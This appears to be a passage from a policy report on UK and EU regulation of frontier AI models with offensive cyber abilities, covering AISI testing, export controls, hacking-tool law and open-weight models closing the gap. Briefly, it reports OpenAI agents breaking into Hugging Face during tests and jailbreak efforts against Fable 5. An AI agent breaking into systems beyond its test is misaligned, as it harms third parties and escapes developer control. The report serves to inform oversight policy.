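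AISI can take a finding like this to the developer, to ministers and to the public, but it can't make the developer act on it. In June it made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic released the model anyway. More recently, two OpenAI tools beat the hardest of AISI's hacking tests in only five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). The result is useful to British defenders, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything.

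AISI's budget is small for its task. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, compared AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That is about £1 for every £25,000, although much of the worldwide spending goes on chips and data centres, and a tester needs far fewer of these. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers AISI lacks, but its safety unit has a little over 40 people.

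### A law promised since 2024

Labour's 2024 election manifesto proposed binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and in the King's Speech that July the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Such a bill could have closed one of the gaps that MPs now complain about, but the government never introduced it. Keir Starmer's government also worked on compulsory testing, but that work lapsed, and the King's Speech of May 2026 included no frontier AI bill.

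Ministers had meanwhile settled on a different approach. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) said that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. This makes sense for a hospital that buys diagnostic software, because health regulators already supervise the hospital. It works poorly for offensive cyber abilities, because the user who does the harm is often a criminal whom no sector regulator supervises. Only the organisation that runs the model can stop that user beforehand.

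Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026 and reorganised the government's work on AI. Narayan, previously a junior minister in the science department, now attends Cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance reports directly to the prime minister.

The reorganisation gave AI more weight in government but did not settle whether to legislate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what companies had to report about such incidents. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range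 of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". By 12 October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". These statements are compatible, mainly because none of them commits the government to a specific action.

Narayan thought a new law unnecessary because, he argued, Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. His reasoning was that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the position. Owners of protected works can bring a civil claim over copying to train a model, but that is not a ban. Copyright law also does little about models that companies train abroad. In *Getty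 Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. Copyright law therefore offers no way to limit who in Britain uses an American cyber model.

Other parliamentarians wanted to go much further. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. Such a ban would probably not affect today's cyber models, which are dangerous at a much lower level of ability. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported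 that the committee called for an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. Such a body could cover models with offensive cyber abilities, but its ability to restrict them would depend on its powers.

### The October measures

The measures that Narayan announced on 12 October mostly concern defence. In two pilot programmes, government experts had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 departments. The government urgently extended this work. It also began planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and said it would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify developers' claims about their systems.

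None of this gives the government power over a release. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The EU's Code of Practice contains much the same rule for its signatories, but in Britain it was only a request, and each developer still decides what counts as adequate control.

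### Whether the cyber bill reaches model developers

The measure most likely to affect developers is a change to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government introduced the bill in November 2025 to update 2018 rules on the security of essential services such as energy, health and drinking water, and to extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the rules must manage the risks to their systems and report serious incidents quickly. A regulator could also designate a company as a critical supplier if its failure could seriously disrupt an essential service.

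Parliament carried the bill over into the session that began in May 2026, and by October it had reached the House of Lords. In late October, Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the bill was at the last stage for substantive amendments. Both Houses must agree on the final text before the bill can become law.

On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. After consulting industry, ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation, which they make under powers given to them by an Act.

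Smith, who opposes the amendment, describes much broader powers. In her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions if they refused. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. The two accounts probably describe the same clause, and both could be accurate, since a clause with a modest purpose can still give ministers wide powers. Smith also complains that the government introduced the amendment so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it.

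Even if Smith is right, the clause would probably not lead to vetting of users. She describes powers to inspect and test, and a developer that passes an inspection can still sell its model to anyone. The bill's purpose is to keep essential services running. It could plausibly require limits on what an AI agent does inside a grid operator's network, because a runaway agent there could cut off electricity. Using the bill to decide which other customers the developer may serve would stretch that purpose.

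But the amendment could let ministers make testing compulsory sooner than a frontier AI bill would, because secondary legislation usually takes much less parliamentary time than a new Act. Hospitals, power companies and data centres are likely to use models from most of the leading developers, so a rule limited to their suppliers might cover nearly all the models that matter.

In August the government also floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors, according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. If such a ban covered AI companies, it would be a different sort of access restriction, stopping a hospital or water company from using a particular developer's model. This would protect them from a supplier they shouldn't trust, but it wouldn't stop attackers from using the same model.

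### What the committee proposes

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first session, in which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, followed by AISI and government officials.

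The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. The committee values AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. It also suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and a law against using models to cause harm, in addition to the hacking offences in the Computer Misuse Act.

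Four of the gaps matter most for access restrictions.

| Gap | What a law could provide | Could it restrict a cyber-capable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory access to models | A public tester can demand a model before release | Only by delaying release, if the developer has to wait for the results |
| Independent verification | Someone other than the developer checks its safety claims | Only if a failed check has legal consequences |
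| Evidence before release | The developer must show that the release is safe enough | Yes, if the evidence supports only a limited release |
| Power to stop | An authority can restrict or halt deployment | Yes, directly |

A statutory right to test models would have changed little for Mythos Preview or Fable 5, because Anthropic let AISI test both. It would matter if a developer refused access or offered only a weaker version for a few days. To be useful, the law would have to specify which version the developer must supply, which safeguards it must switch off, and how long before release AISI must receive the model. If developers also had to wait for the results, slow testing would delay releases. The EU avoids this problem because the Commission can demand a model for evaluation, but a provider doesn't need its approval to release the model.

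Britain could enforce the demand against some companies more easily than others. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. A Chinese developer with no business in Britain could ignore the demand. If that developer published its model's parameters, AISI would get the model at the same time as everyone else.

**Independent verification** would test claims such as Anthropic's statement in June that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough for a public release. Anthropic used a bug bounty and outside testers but interpreted the results itself. An independent auditor could have examined that interpretation. An auditor could also check parts of an access programme that model tests don't cover, such as whether only the staff named by a vetted bank use its access. However, the value of an audit depends on the standard it applies, and Anthropic had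 never published a measurable standard for "robust enough".

The government and the committee agree most on verification. The government wants to support British work on it, and the committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems. Pursuing this could produce good auditors, but it also gives Britain some reason to keep its checks agreeable to the companies that would pay for them.

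**Evidence before release** could lead a developer to vet its users without anyone ordering it to, because the developer's evidence might be strong enough to justify giving 50 checked organisations access but too weak to justify a public release.

The EU's Code already works roughly like this, but it lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately make that decision, and the first of the ten gaps it lists is the lack of defined risk thresholds. A public threshold would stop a company from choosing one so high that its model never reached it.

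Parliament would struggle to write a good threshold into law, however. A threshold at Mythos Preview's level would have covered one or two models in April. By November it would probably have covered several on general sale and at least one that anyone could download. Ministers could update the threshold through secondary legislation, with advice from AISI, but at the pace of progress AISI has measured, they might have to do so more than once a year.

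**A power to stop deployments** could lead most directly to an access restriction, because the missing power the committee describes includes restricting a deployment as well as halting it. In June, an authority with this power could have told Anthropic to limit Fable 5 to vetted users until AISI had finished trying to break its safeguards. The authority would have had to decide within days, on conflicting evidence, and might have kept a reasonably safe model from millions of people or allowed the release of an unsafe one.

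A national power to keep a model off the market also works less well for cyber misuse than for most dangers. If Britain keeps a dangerous medicine off the market, British patients are protected from it. If it keeps a hacking model off the market, an attacker abroad can still use the model against a British hospital, and the hospital can't use it for defence. A British order would protect Britain from attackers abroad only if the developer applied it worldwide. A developer might do that if it hadn't launched the model yet and wanted one set of rules for everybody. It might instead block only British customers.

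Testing and verification don't have this weakness. If AISI learns in advance that a model can take over a certain kind of network, British organisations can prepare for attacks from anywhere. For a country acting alone, a power to examine cyber models is therefore probably more useful than a power to stop them. A power to stop them is easier to justify if several countries use it together, or if the danger comes from something the developer does inside Britain.

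The gap the committee identified on internal deployment and containment also matters because of that second possibility. Limits on customers would not have prevented the July break-ins, but rules for the tests developers run in London could prevent similar accidents there. The committee treats irreversible release, such as publishing a model's parameters, as a separate gap and makes a separate recommendation for it.

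### The fear of losing access

Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, which here means by mid-January 2027. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin quotes him as saying the problem would be if Britain took such a step and "lost access to the frontier models". He said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that a country with rules but no companies to apply them to would be no better off than one with companies and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports his view that it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear.

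Reynolds's warning could refer to British businesses losing the chance to buy a model or to AISI losing early access to one, and the evidence differs for each.

The best figures on businesses come from the research organisation GovAI. Smith reports its finding that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction and notes that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own to fall back on. She cites the PHP flaws, which researchers found partly with OpenAI's tools, as an example of why access matters for security.

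These figures support Reynolds only weakly. Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't have caused its 7%. The gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide, and it suggests that a law like the EU's might delay or prevent about four more releases in every hundred. That estimate is rough. It could be too high, because the EU has many other digital laws that could explain the difference. It could also be too low, because the Commission has been able to fine developers only since August, and because Britain is a smaller market that a company could more easily do without. The length of the delays also matters. A hospital can usually wait a week for a new model, but a permanent refusal would leave it with weaker tools than its attackers.

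Officials fear that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose early access to US tools, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Bertuzzi reports that the leading labs favour AISI because it can't regulate them, which supports this fear. However, OpenAI quickly offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator, and this is evidence against the fear.

The government's experience this autumn also weakens the argument. Britain had no frontier AI law, yet the government needed weeks of talks with companies and the US government to keep AISI's access. Avoiding legislation may make developers more willing to cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. A company under commercial pressure could shorten a test, and an American order could end it.

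Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is legally right, since a country can attach conditions to what companies sell there, wherever they are based. Whether the companies accept those conditions depends on how much they want British customers. His committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most advanced models. This makes it hard for Britain to control how they develop a model, but easier to set conditions for selling it in Britain.

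The EU's experience partly supports Byrne. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed its Code of Practice and still do business there. Although Britain has less to offer them, it could make fewer demands. A company that has written a Model Report for the AI Office could give AISI a copy with almost no extra work. AISI would then have the company's test results and its reasons for the release, though it would still need access to the model to check them. Only companies with a model unavailable in the EU would have to write anything new.

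The amendment to the cyber bill is harder to reconcile with Reynolds's position. If Smith reads it correctly, the government proposed in October to give itself power to test foreign developers' models, and in December the business secretary warned that compulsory testing could drive those developers away. Ministers could reply that a discretionary power over critical suppliers is much narrower than a duty to test every frontier model before release. That distinction is fair, but in drawing it they would concede that some compulsory testing may be worth the risk.

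Britain could reduce the risk to AISI by giving the new powers to a separate regulator. AISI would remain a body that companies invite in, and the regulator would deal with those that refuse. The arrangement would work only if companies believed that AISI wouldn't automatically pass their results to the regulator. But if AISI kept all results confidential, the regulator might approve a release that AISI knew to be dangerous. A workable compromise might be for AISI to share only findings above an agreed severity, and to tell the developer first.

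### A rule agreed with other countries

The day before Reynolds spoke, Metreweli called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, like safety assessment for aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter presents Reynolds's interview as a rejection of calls for legislation, but he could accept her aim if the requirement came from an international agreement.

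The government hopes to reach an international agreement through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Its proposed Manchester Compact would cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. The committee also wants international action and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety. An agreement that included the United States and China would largely answer the objection about access, because a developer couldn't avoid the rules by withholding its models from one country.

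Such an agreement could take years, and the two countries whose consent matters most are competing to build the strongest models. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before the talks conclude. A duty to share test evidence with AISI would be among the easiest protections to introduce early, since it would cost developers little and wouldn't stop them from selling anything.

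## Export-control and hacking-tool laws applied to AI models

Some EU and UK laws already restrict who may receive hacking tools. Export-control law requires companies to get a licence before sending certain items abroad, and criminal law punishes people who make or supply tools for hacking. Neither clearly covers a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking. US law was unclear in the same way, but in June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models.

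### What the intrusion-software entries control

The EU and the UK take much of their lists of dual-use items from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries agree on what to control. The EU's list is in Annex I of Regulation 2021/821. Exporting a listed item from the EU always requires a licence, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from AEB, which sells export-control software. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) includes a dual-use list with the same categories.

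Several entries concern "intrusion software", and Crowell & Moring's *Close of Comments on Commerce Cyber Rule* sets out the two-part definition. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

An exploit that bypasses an operating system's memory protections and takes control of the machine is intrusion software. The crash file for the FFmpeg flaw does not qualify, because it only makes the program stop. The React exploit runs an attacker's instructions on a server, but it qualifies only if its author also built it to evade monitoring or defeat a protection.

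As Just Security explained, the entries don't control intrusion software itself. They control what people use to make and run it.

| Entry | What it controls | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | None for defenders |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed for the same purposes | Tools that only install updates the system's owner has authorised |
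| 4E001 | The know-how for developing intrusion software or the items above | Vulnerability disclosure and incident response |

The disclosure exception covers finding a flaw, reporting it, and analysing it with the people responsible for fixing it. The other covers exchanging necessary information with the people responsible for dealing with an incident. A researcher in Berlin can therefore explain an exploit to a maintainer in Brazil without a licence. But both exceptions apply only to know-how, so a company that exported an exploit-generating tool to the same maintainer couldn't rely on them.

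Whether a model is such a tool depends mainly on the meaning of "specially designed". Mythos Preview probably isn't one, because Anthropic did not train it to write exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber is more likely to qualify, since OpenAI trained it to be better at security work and to refuse it less often. OpenAI could argue that it designed the model to find and test flaws. The EU regulation doesn't define "specially designed", and each member state has its own licensing authority, so two authorities could disagree about the same model.

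It is also unclear whether a model's parameters count as software. The regulation treats software as programs, which are sequences of instructions, and parameters are numbers that do nothing without a program to run them. The Biden administration created a new entry to control the export of parameters, which suggests that US officials did not think the existing entries were enough. The Trump administration rescinded the new entry. The EU updated Annex I on 20 November 2026, but AEB's summary of the changes mentions neither AI models nor intrusion software.

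### Three ways a model can leave the country

A developer in Paris with a model that writes good exploits can generally supply it to a hospital in Germany without an export licence, because both are in the EU. Supplying it to a customer outside the EU, such as one in Brazil, is harder.

A developer that sends a model's parameters to a customer outside the EU has clearly exported them, however they are classified, because the regulation's definition of an export, reproduced by EU Monitor, includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU. The developer then needs a licence if the parameters fall under one of the entries, but whether they do is disputed. The same question arises when a company copies a model to its own data centre abroad. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union (2021) suggested general licences or shared interpretations to limit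 the paperwork for transfers to a cloud.

If the customer uses the model online, its parameters stay in Paris. But the definition of an export also covers software made available "in an electronic form" to people outside the EU. A lawyer could argue that the developer has made the model available to anyone who can run it. Another could respond that the customer receives only the model's answers, not the software.

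The model's answers could also be exports. If it tells the Brazilian customer how to build an exploit that defeats a phone's protections, the developer may have exported listed know-how, even if the model itself isn't listed. The disclosure exception would apply if the customer maintained the phone's software, but probably not if the customer only wanted to attack it. Applying for a licence for each answer would be impractical, so the developer would have to know who was asking and why, as it does when it screens requests.

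If the developer publishes the parameters, the public-domain exemption probably applies. Annex I and the UK list don't control software made available without restrictions on passing it on, and copyright alone doesn't count as a restriction. A licence that forbids users to share the model would count, but one that only forbids using it for crime probably wouldn't. Oddly, a developer may therefore need an export licence to give the parameters to one vetted foreign company but not to publish them worldwide.

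Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the act of publishing or only what is already public. In 2013 a Dutch court held that the virologist Ron Fouchier needed an export licence to publish research on making bird flu spread between mammals. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left the question open. A government that wanted to stop a developer from publishing a listed model could likewise argue that publishing it requires a licence, but only before the model is public.

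EU and UK export law also applies only to exports from the EU and the UK, so it does not cover Anthropic serving a Brazilian customer from a data centre in the US. Among leading developers, London-based Google DeepMind is the most likely to need a UK licence.

### Powers over unlisted items

Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, a government can require a licence for a model that isn't on any list if the model may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to making military equipment in a country under an arms embargo. A model that helps with espionage doesn't obviously do either.

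Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items. According to Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* (2021), its controls aim to prevent internal repression and serious human rights violations. The controls apply only to items specially designed for covert surveillance of people, so they fit spyware much better than a general-purpose model.

Article 9 is more promising, because it lets a member state write its own export-control list for reasons of public security or human rights. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that under Article 10 other member states can then require licences for the same items. If France listed models above a certain level of cyber ability, Germany could rely on the French entry to control exports of those models from Germany.

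In the UK, an exporter must apply for a licence if it has concerns about how a customer will use an item or if the government tells it of such concerns (Global Sanctions' *Export controls*). Since 2022 ministers have also been able to require a licence for unlisted items meant for the armed forces, police or security services of certain countries, including China. They do this by telling the exporter, so they could act against one model within days. The US used a similar power against Anthropic.

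### The US controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the requirement covered foreign nationals inside the US, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

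Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

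The US government had often sent such letters about chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter also covered civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether online access was an export. Mayer Brown cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

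Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. An expert can do that with a lot of work, but US rules still don't treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the US as an export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model from its answers isn't enough to make access to the model an export.

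*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is somewhat more favourable to the government. Rozenshtein thinks a model's parameters fit export law best, but controlling them wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Dangerous answers could themselves count as technology. A ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

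The evidence for this was weak. The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran this test itself, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

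In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the government had followed the required process. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later said that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

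On 26 June the government relaxed the order for Mythos 5, but only for approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June it withdrew the controls completely, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

European users lost access to Fable 5 for about as long as Americans did, and everyone could still use Anthropic's older models. European members of Glasswing also lost access to Mythos 5. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", while the Commission opened talks with the White House (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)).

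Europeans waited longer for Mythos 5. According to Techzine, only approved US organisations could use the model after 30 June. The law no longer required a licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners to readmit. A court would find this informal restriction harder to review than the legal one because there was no order to challenge. The Commission's planned steps for withdrawn access would also have to cover this case.

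In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) criticises the order for sorting users by nationality instead of by threat. The order denied the models to a French hospital's security team but not to an American criminal. He doubts that US officials were targeting Europe, because they had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone. Export law was probably the only power they could use immediately, and it applies to foreigners. The EU and UK would have the same problem if they used export law against a dangerous model, because people at home could still use it.

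### When supplying a tool is a crime

Criminal law also applies to supply within a country, but liability depends on what the supplier intended or believed. The main provisions are section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and Article 7 of EU Directive 2013/40, which member states must implement in national law.

| Provision | What the person does | What they must intend or believe |
|---|---|---|
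| Section 3A(1) | Makes, adapts, supplies or offers a tool | Intends it to be used in a hacking offence |
| Section 3A(2) | Supplies or offers a tool | Believes it is likely to be used in a hacking offence |
| Section 3A(3) | Obtains a tool | Intends to use it in a hacking offence, or to have it supplied for one |
| Article 7 | Makes, sells, obtains for use or distributes a program designed primarily for hacking offences, or a password | Intends it to be used in a hacking offence |

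A provider that sells access on a criminal forum and advertises help with breaking into computers would probably break both laws. Anthropic and OpenAI don't intend their customers to commit crimes, so only section 3A(2), on likely use, might worry them.

Whether supply is an offence under section 3A depends on what counts as the "article" supplied, which can include any program or data. Suppose one in a thousand requests for an exploit comes from a criminal. If each exploit is a separate article, the provider has no reason to believe that any particular one is likely to be used in a crime. If the article is the whole model, the provider can be almost certain that somebody will misuse it.

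The second reading would also criminalise companies that sell ordinary penetration-testing tools. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance weighs against that reading, since prosecutors should consider whether a tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels. A prosecution over the general release of a model therefore seems unlikely.

A single account is different, because a provider's staff who see a customer using the model to break into a bank without permission, and keep serving that customer, may well believe that the next exploit is likely to be used in a crime. This gives providers a reason to close such accounts, but also a slight incentive not to look at how customers use the model, because the offence requires actual belief, not just carelessness. The AI Act partly corrects this for models with systemic risk by requiring their providers to keep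 assessing misuse.

Most defenders don't break hacking-tool laws. A penetration tester with the owner's permission isn't planning an offence, and neither is a researcher who attacks a private copy of PHP. Publishing the exploit afterwards is riskier in the UK. A researcher may release it so that site owners can test their fixes, but still believe that criminals are likely to use it. That belief can be enough for an offence under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which has no explicit defence for good motives.

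Article 7 of the directive protects researchers better because it requires intent and covers only programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences. According to the preamble, legislators wanted to avoid criminalising tools made for legitimate purposes such as security testing. Germany's 2007 law on hacking tools, which predates the directive, raised similar concerns among researchers. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law does not cover a tool merely because it could be used for crime. A general-purpose model would therefore probably fall outside the German law too. But the directive sets only a minimum, so member states can adopt stricter rules.

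The UK's main reform proposal is a statutory defence for security researchers. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, said the government was looking at a defence that would let researchers find and share vulnerabilities if they met certain safeguards. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that has sought this for years, wants courts to weigh the work's benefits against its harms and consider whether the work was proportionate, well intended and competent.

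Such a defence would mainly help people who test live systems without permission, which section 1 of the Act forbids. It could also indirectly protect companies that supply models for those tests, because they would no longer be helping someone commit an offence. But someone who publishes an exploit believing that criminals will use it would still need a separate defence under section 3A.

AI models make a legal defence for security researchers harder to write. An agent can test thousands of other people's systems in an afternoon, and a flaw in its instructions could damage many of them before anyone noticed. Parliament might reasonably protect a researcher who checks one hospital's website more readily than one who uses an agent to test every hospital in the country.

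### How researchers got the export rules changed

Security researchers have already persuaded governments to rewrite one set of export controls, the intrusion-software entries that Wassenaar's members added in 2013. The entries covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software and for "communication with" it, but many defensive products communicate with malicious software to study it. The control on know-how had no exception for reporting flaws, so a researcher might have needed a licence to tell a foreign company how someone could break into its product.

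In the Federal Register (2015), the US set out how it would apply these entries and asked for comments. In joint comments published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), opponents asked the government to control know-how only when it is transferred to governments or for military or police use. They also wanted penetration-testing tools for private users to be mostly exempt from individual licences.

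The US dropped its proposal and renegotiated the text with the other countries. According to the official account on GovInfo, the revised text of December 2017 replaced the broad wording with "command and control" and exempted tools for authorised updates and know-how exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The EU adopted the original entries in 2014 and the revised ones in 2018. The US adopted the revised entries only in 2021, according to Wilson Sonsini.

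The researchers got less than they asked for, because the control on know-how still applies to private recipients. But the exemption for disclosure is easier to apply than a test of good intentions, because it depends on whether the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw, which both sides can usually show. A law restricting models could use the same idea, for example by guaranteeing maintainers access to findings about their own software.

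The revision also shows the value of consulting people before a rule takes effect. In 2015 the US consulted researchers and found the problem before its own rule could harm them. In June 2026 it consulted neither users nor allied governments, and maintainers and hospitals lost access to the models along with everyone else.

However, it took four years of consultation to agree on the correction, and a list that changes that slowly can't keep up with models whose abilities double in months. Russia has since made agreement harder by blocking updates to the Wassenaar list, and the EU has begun to add controls without waiting for consensus (Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025)). The European Commission (2026) is now evaluating the whole dual-use regulation. If it proposes an entry for AI models, it will need to extend the defenders' exception, which covers know-how, to the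 models themselves. Otherwise, a European company could need a licence to let a foreign maintainer use its best model to fix a flaw.

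## Downloadable models that no access rule can recall

In 2026, restricting access to a leading closed model kept comparable abilities from the general public for about five months, until anyone could download a similar model. No EU or UK authority can take back a file that people have already copied. The AI Act can require a provider to reduce the risk before publishing a model's parameters, but the EU has little power over the Chinese companies that publish the strongest downloadable models.

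### How far open models are behind

On 4 June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Six weeks later AISI published a measurement of the gap. AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested the models on The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack. It then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

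Open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This estimate reflects the best open models' strongest results. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. However, AISI may have slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune its set-up for them. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

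AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but later open models did repeat it.

| Open model | Parameters published | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Opus 4.6 on separate tasks, Opus 4.5 on the network | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Late July | None identified; well below the leaders | Not measured |
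| GLM-5.3 | By early September | Mythos Preview, on writing exploits | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | Mythos 5, on simulated networks | About 5 months |

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, still fell well short of the leading models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its US counterpart, it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It was also given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and could not use any of them to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models succeeded with 20 on average.

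GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came much closer to Mythos Preview. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Mythos 5 had outscored Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests, so by November at the latest the public could download a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. In June, CEPS's pessimistic scenario had this happening within 18 months.

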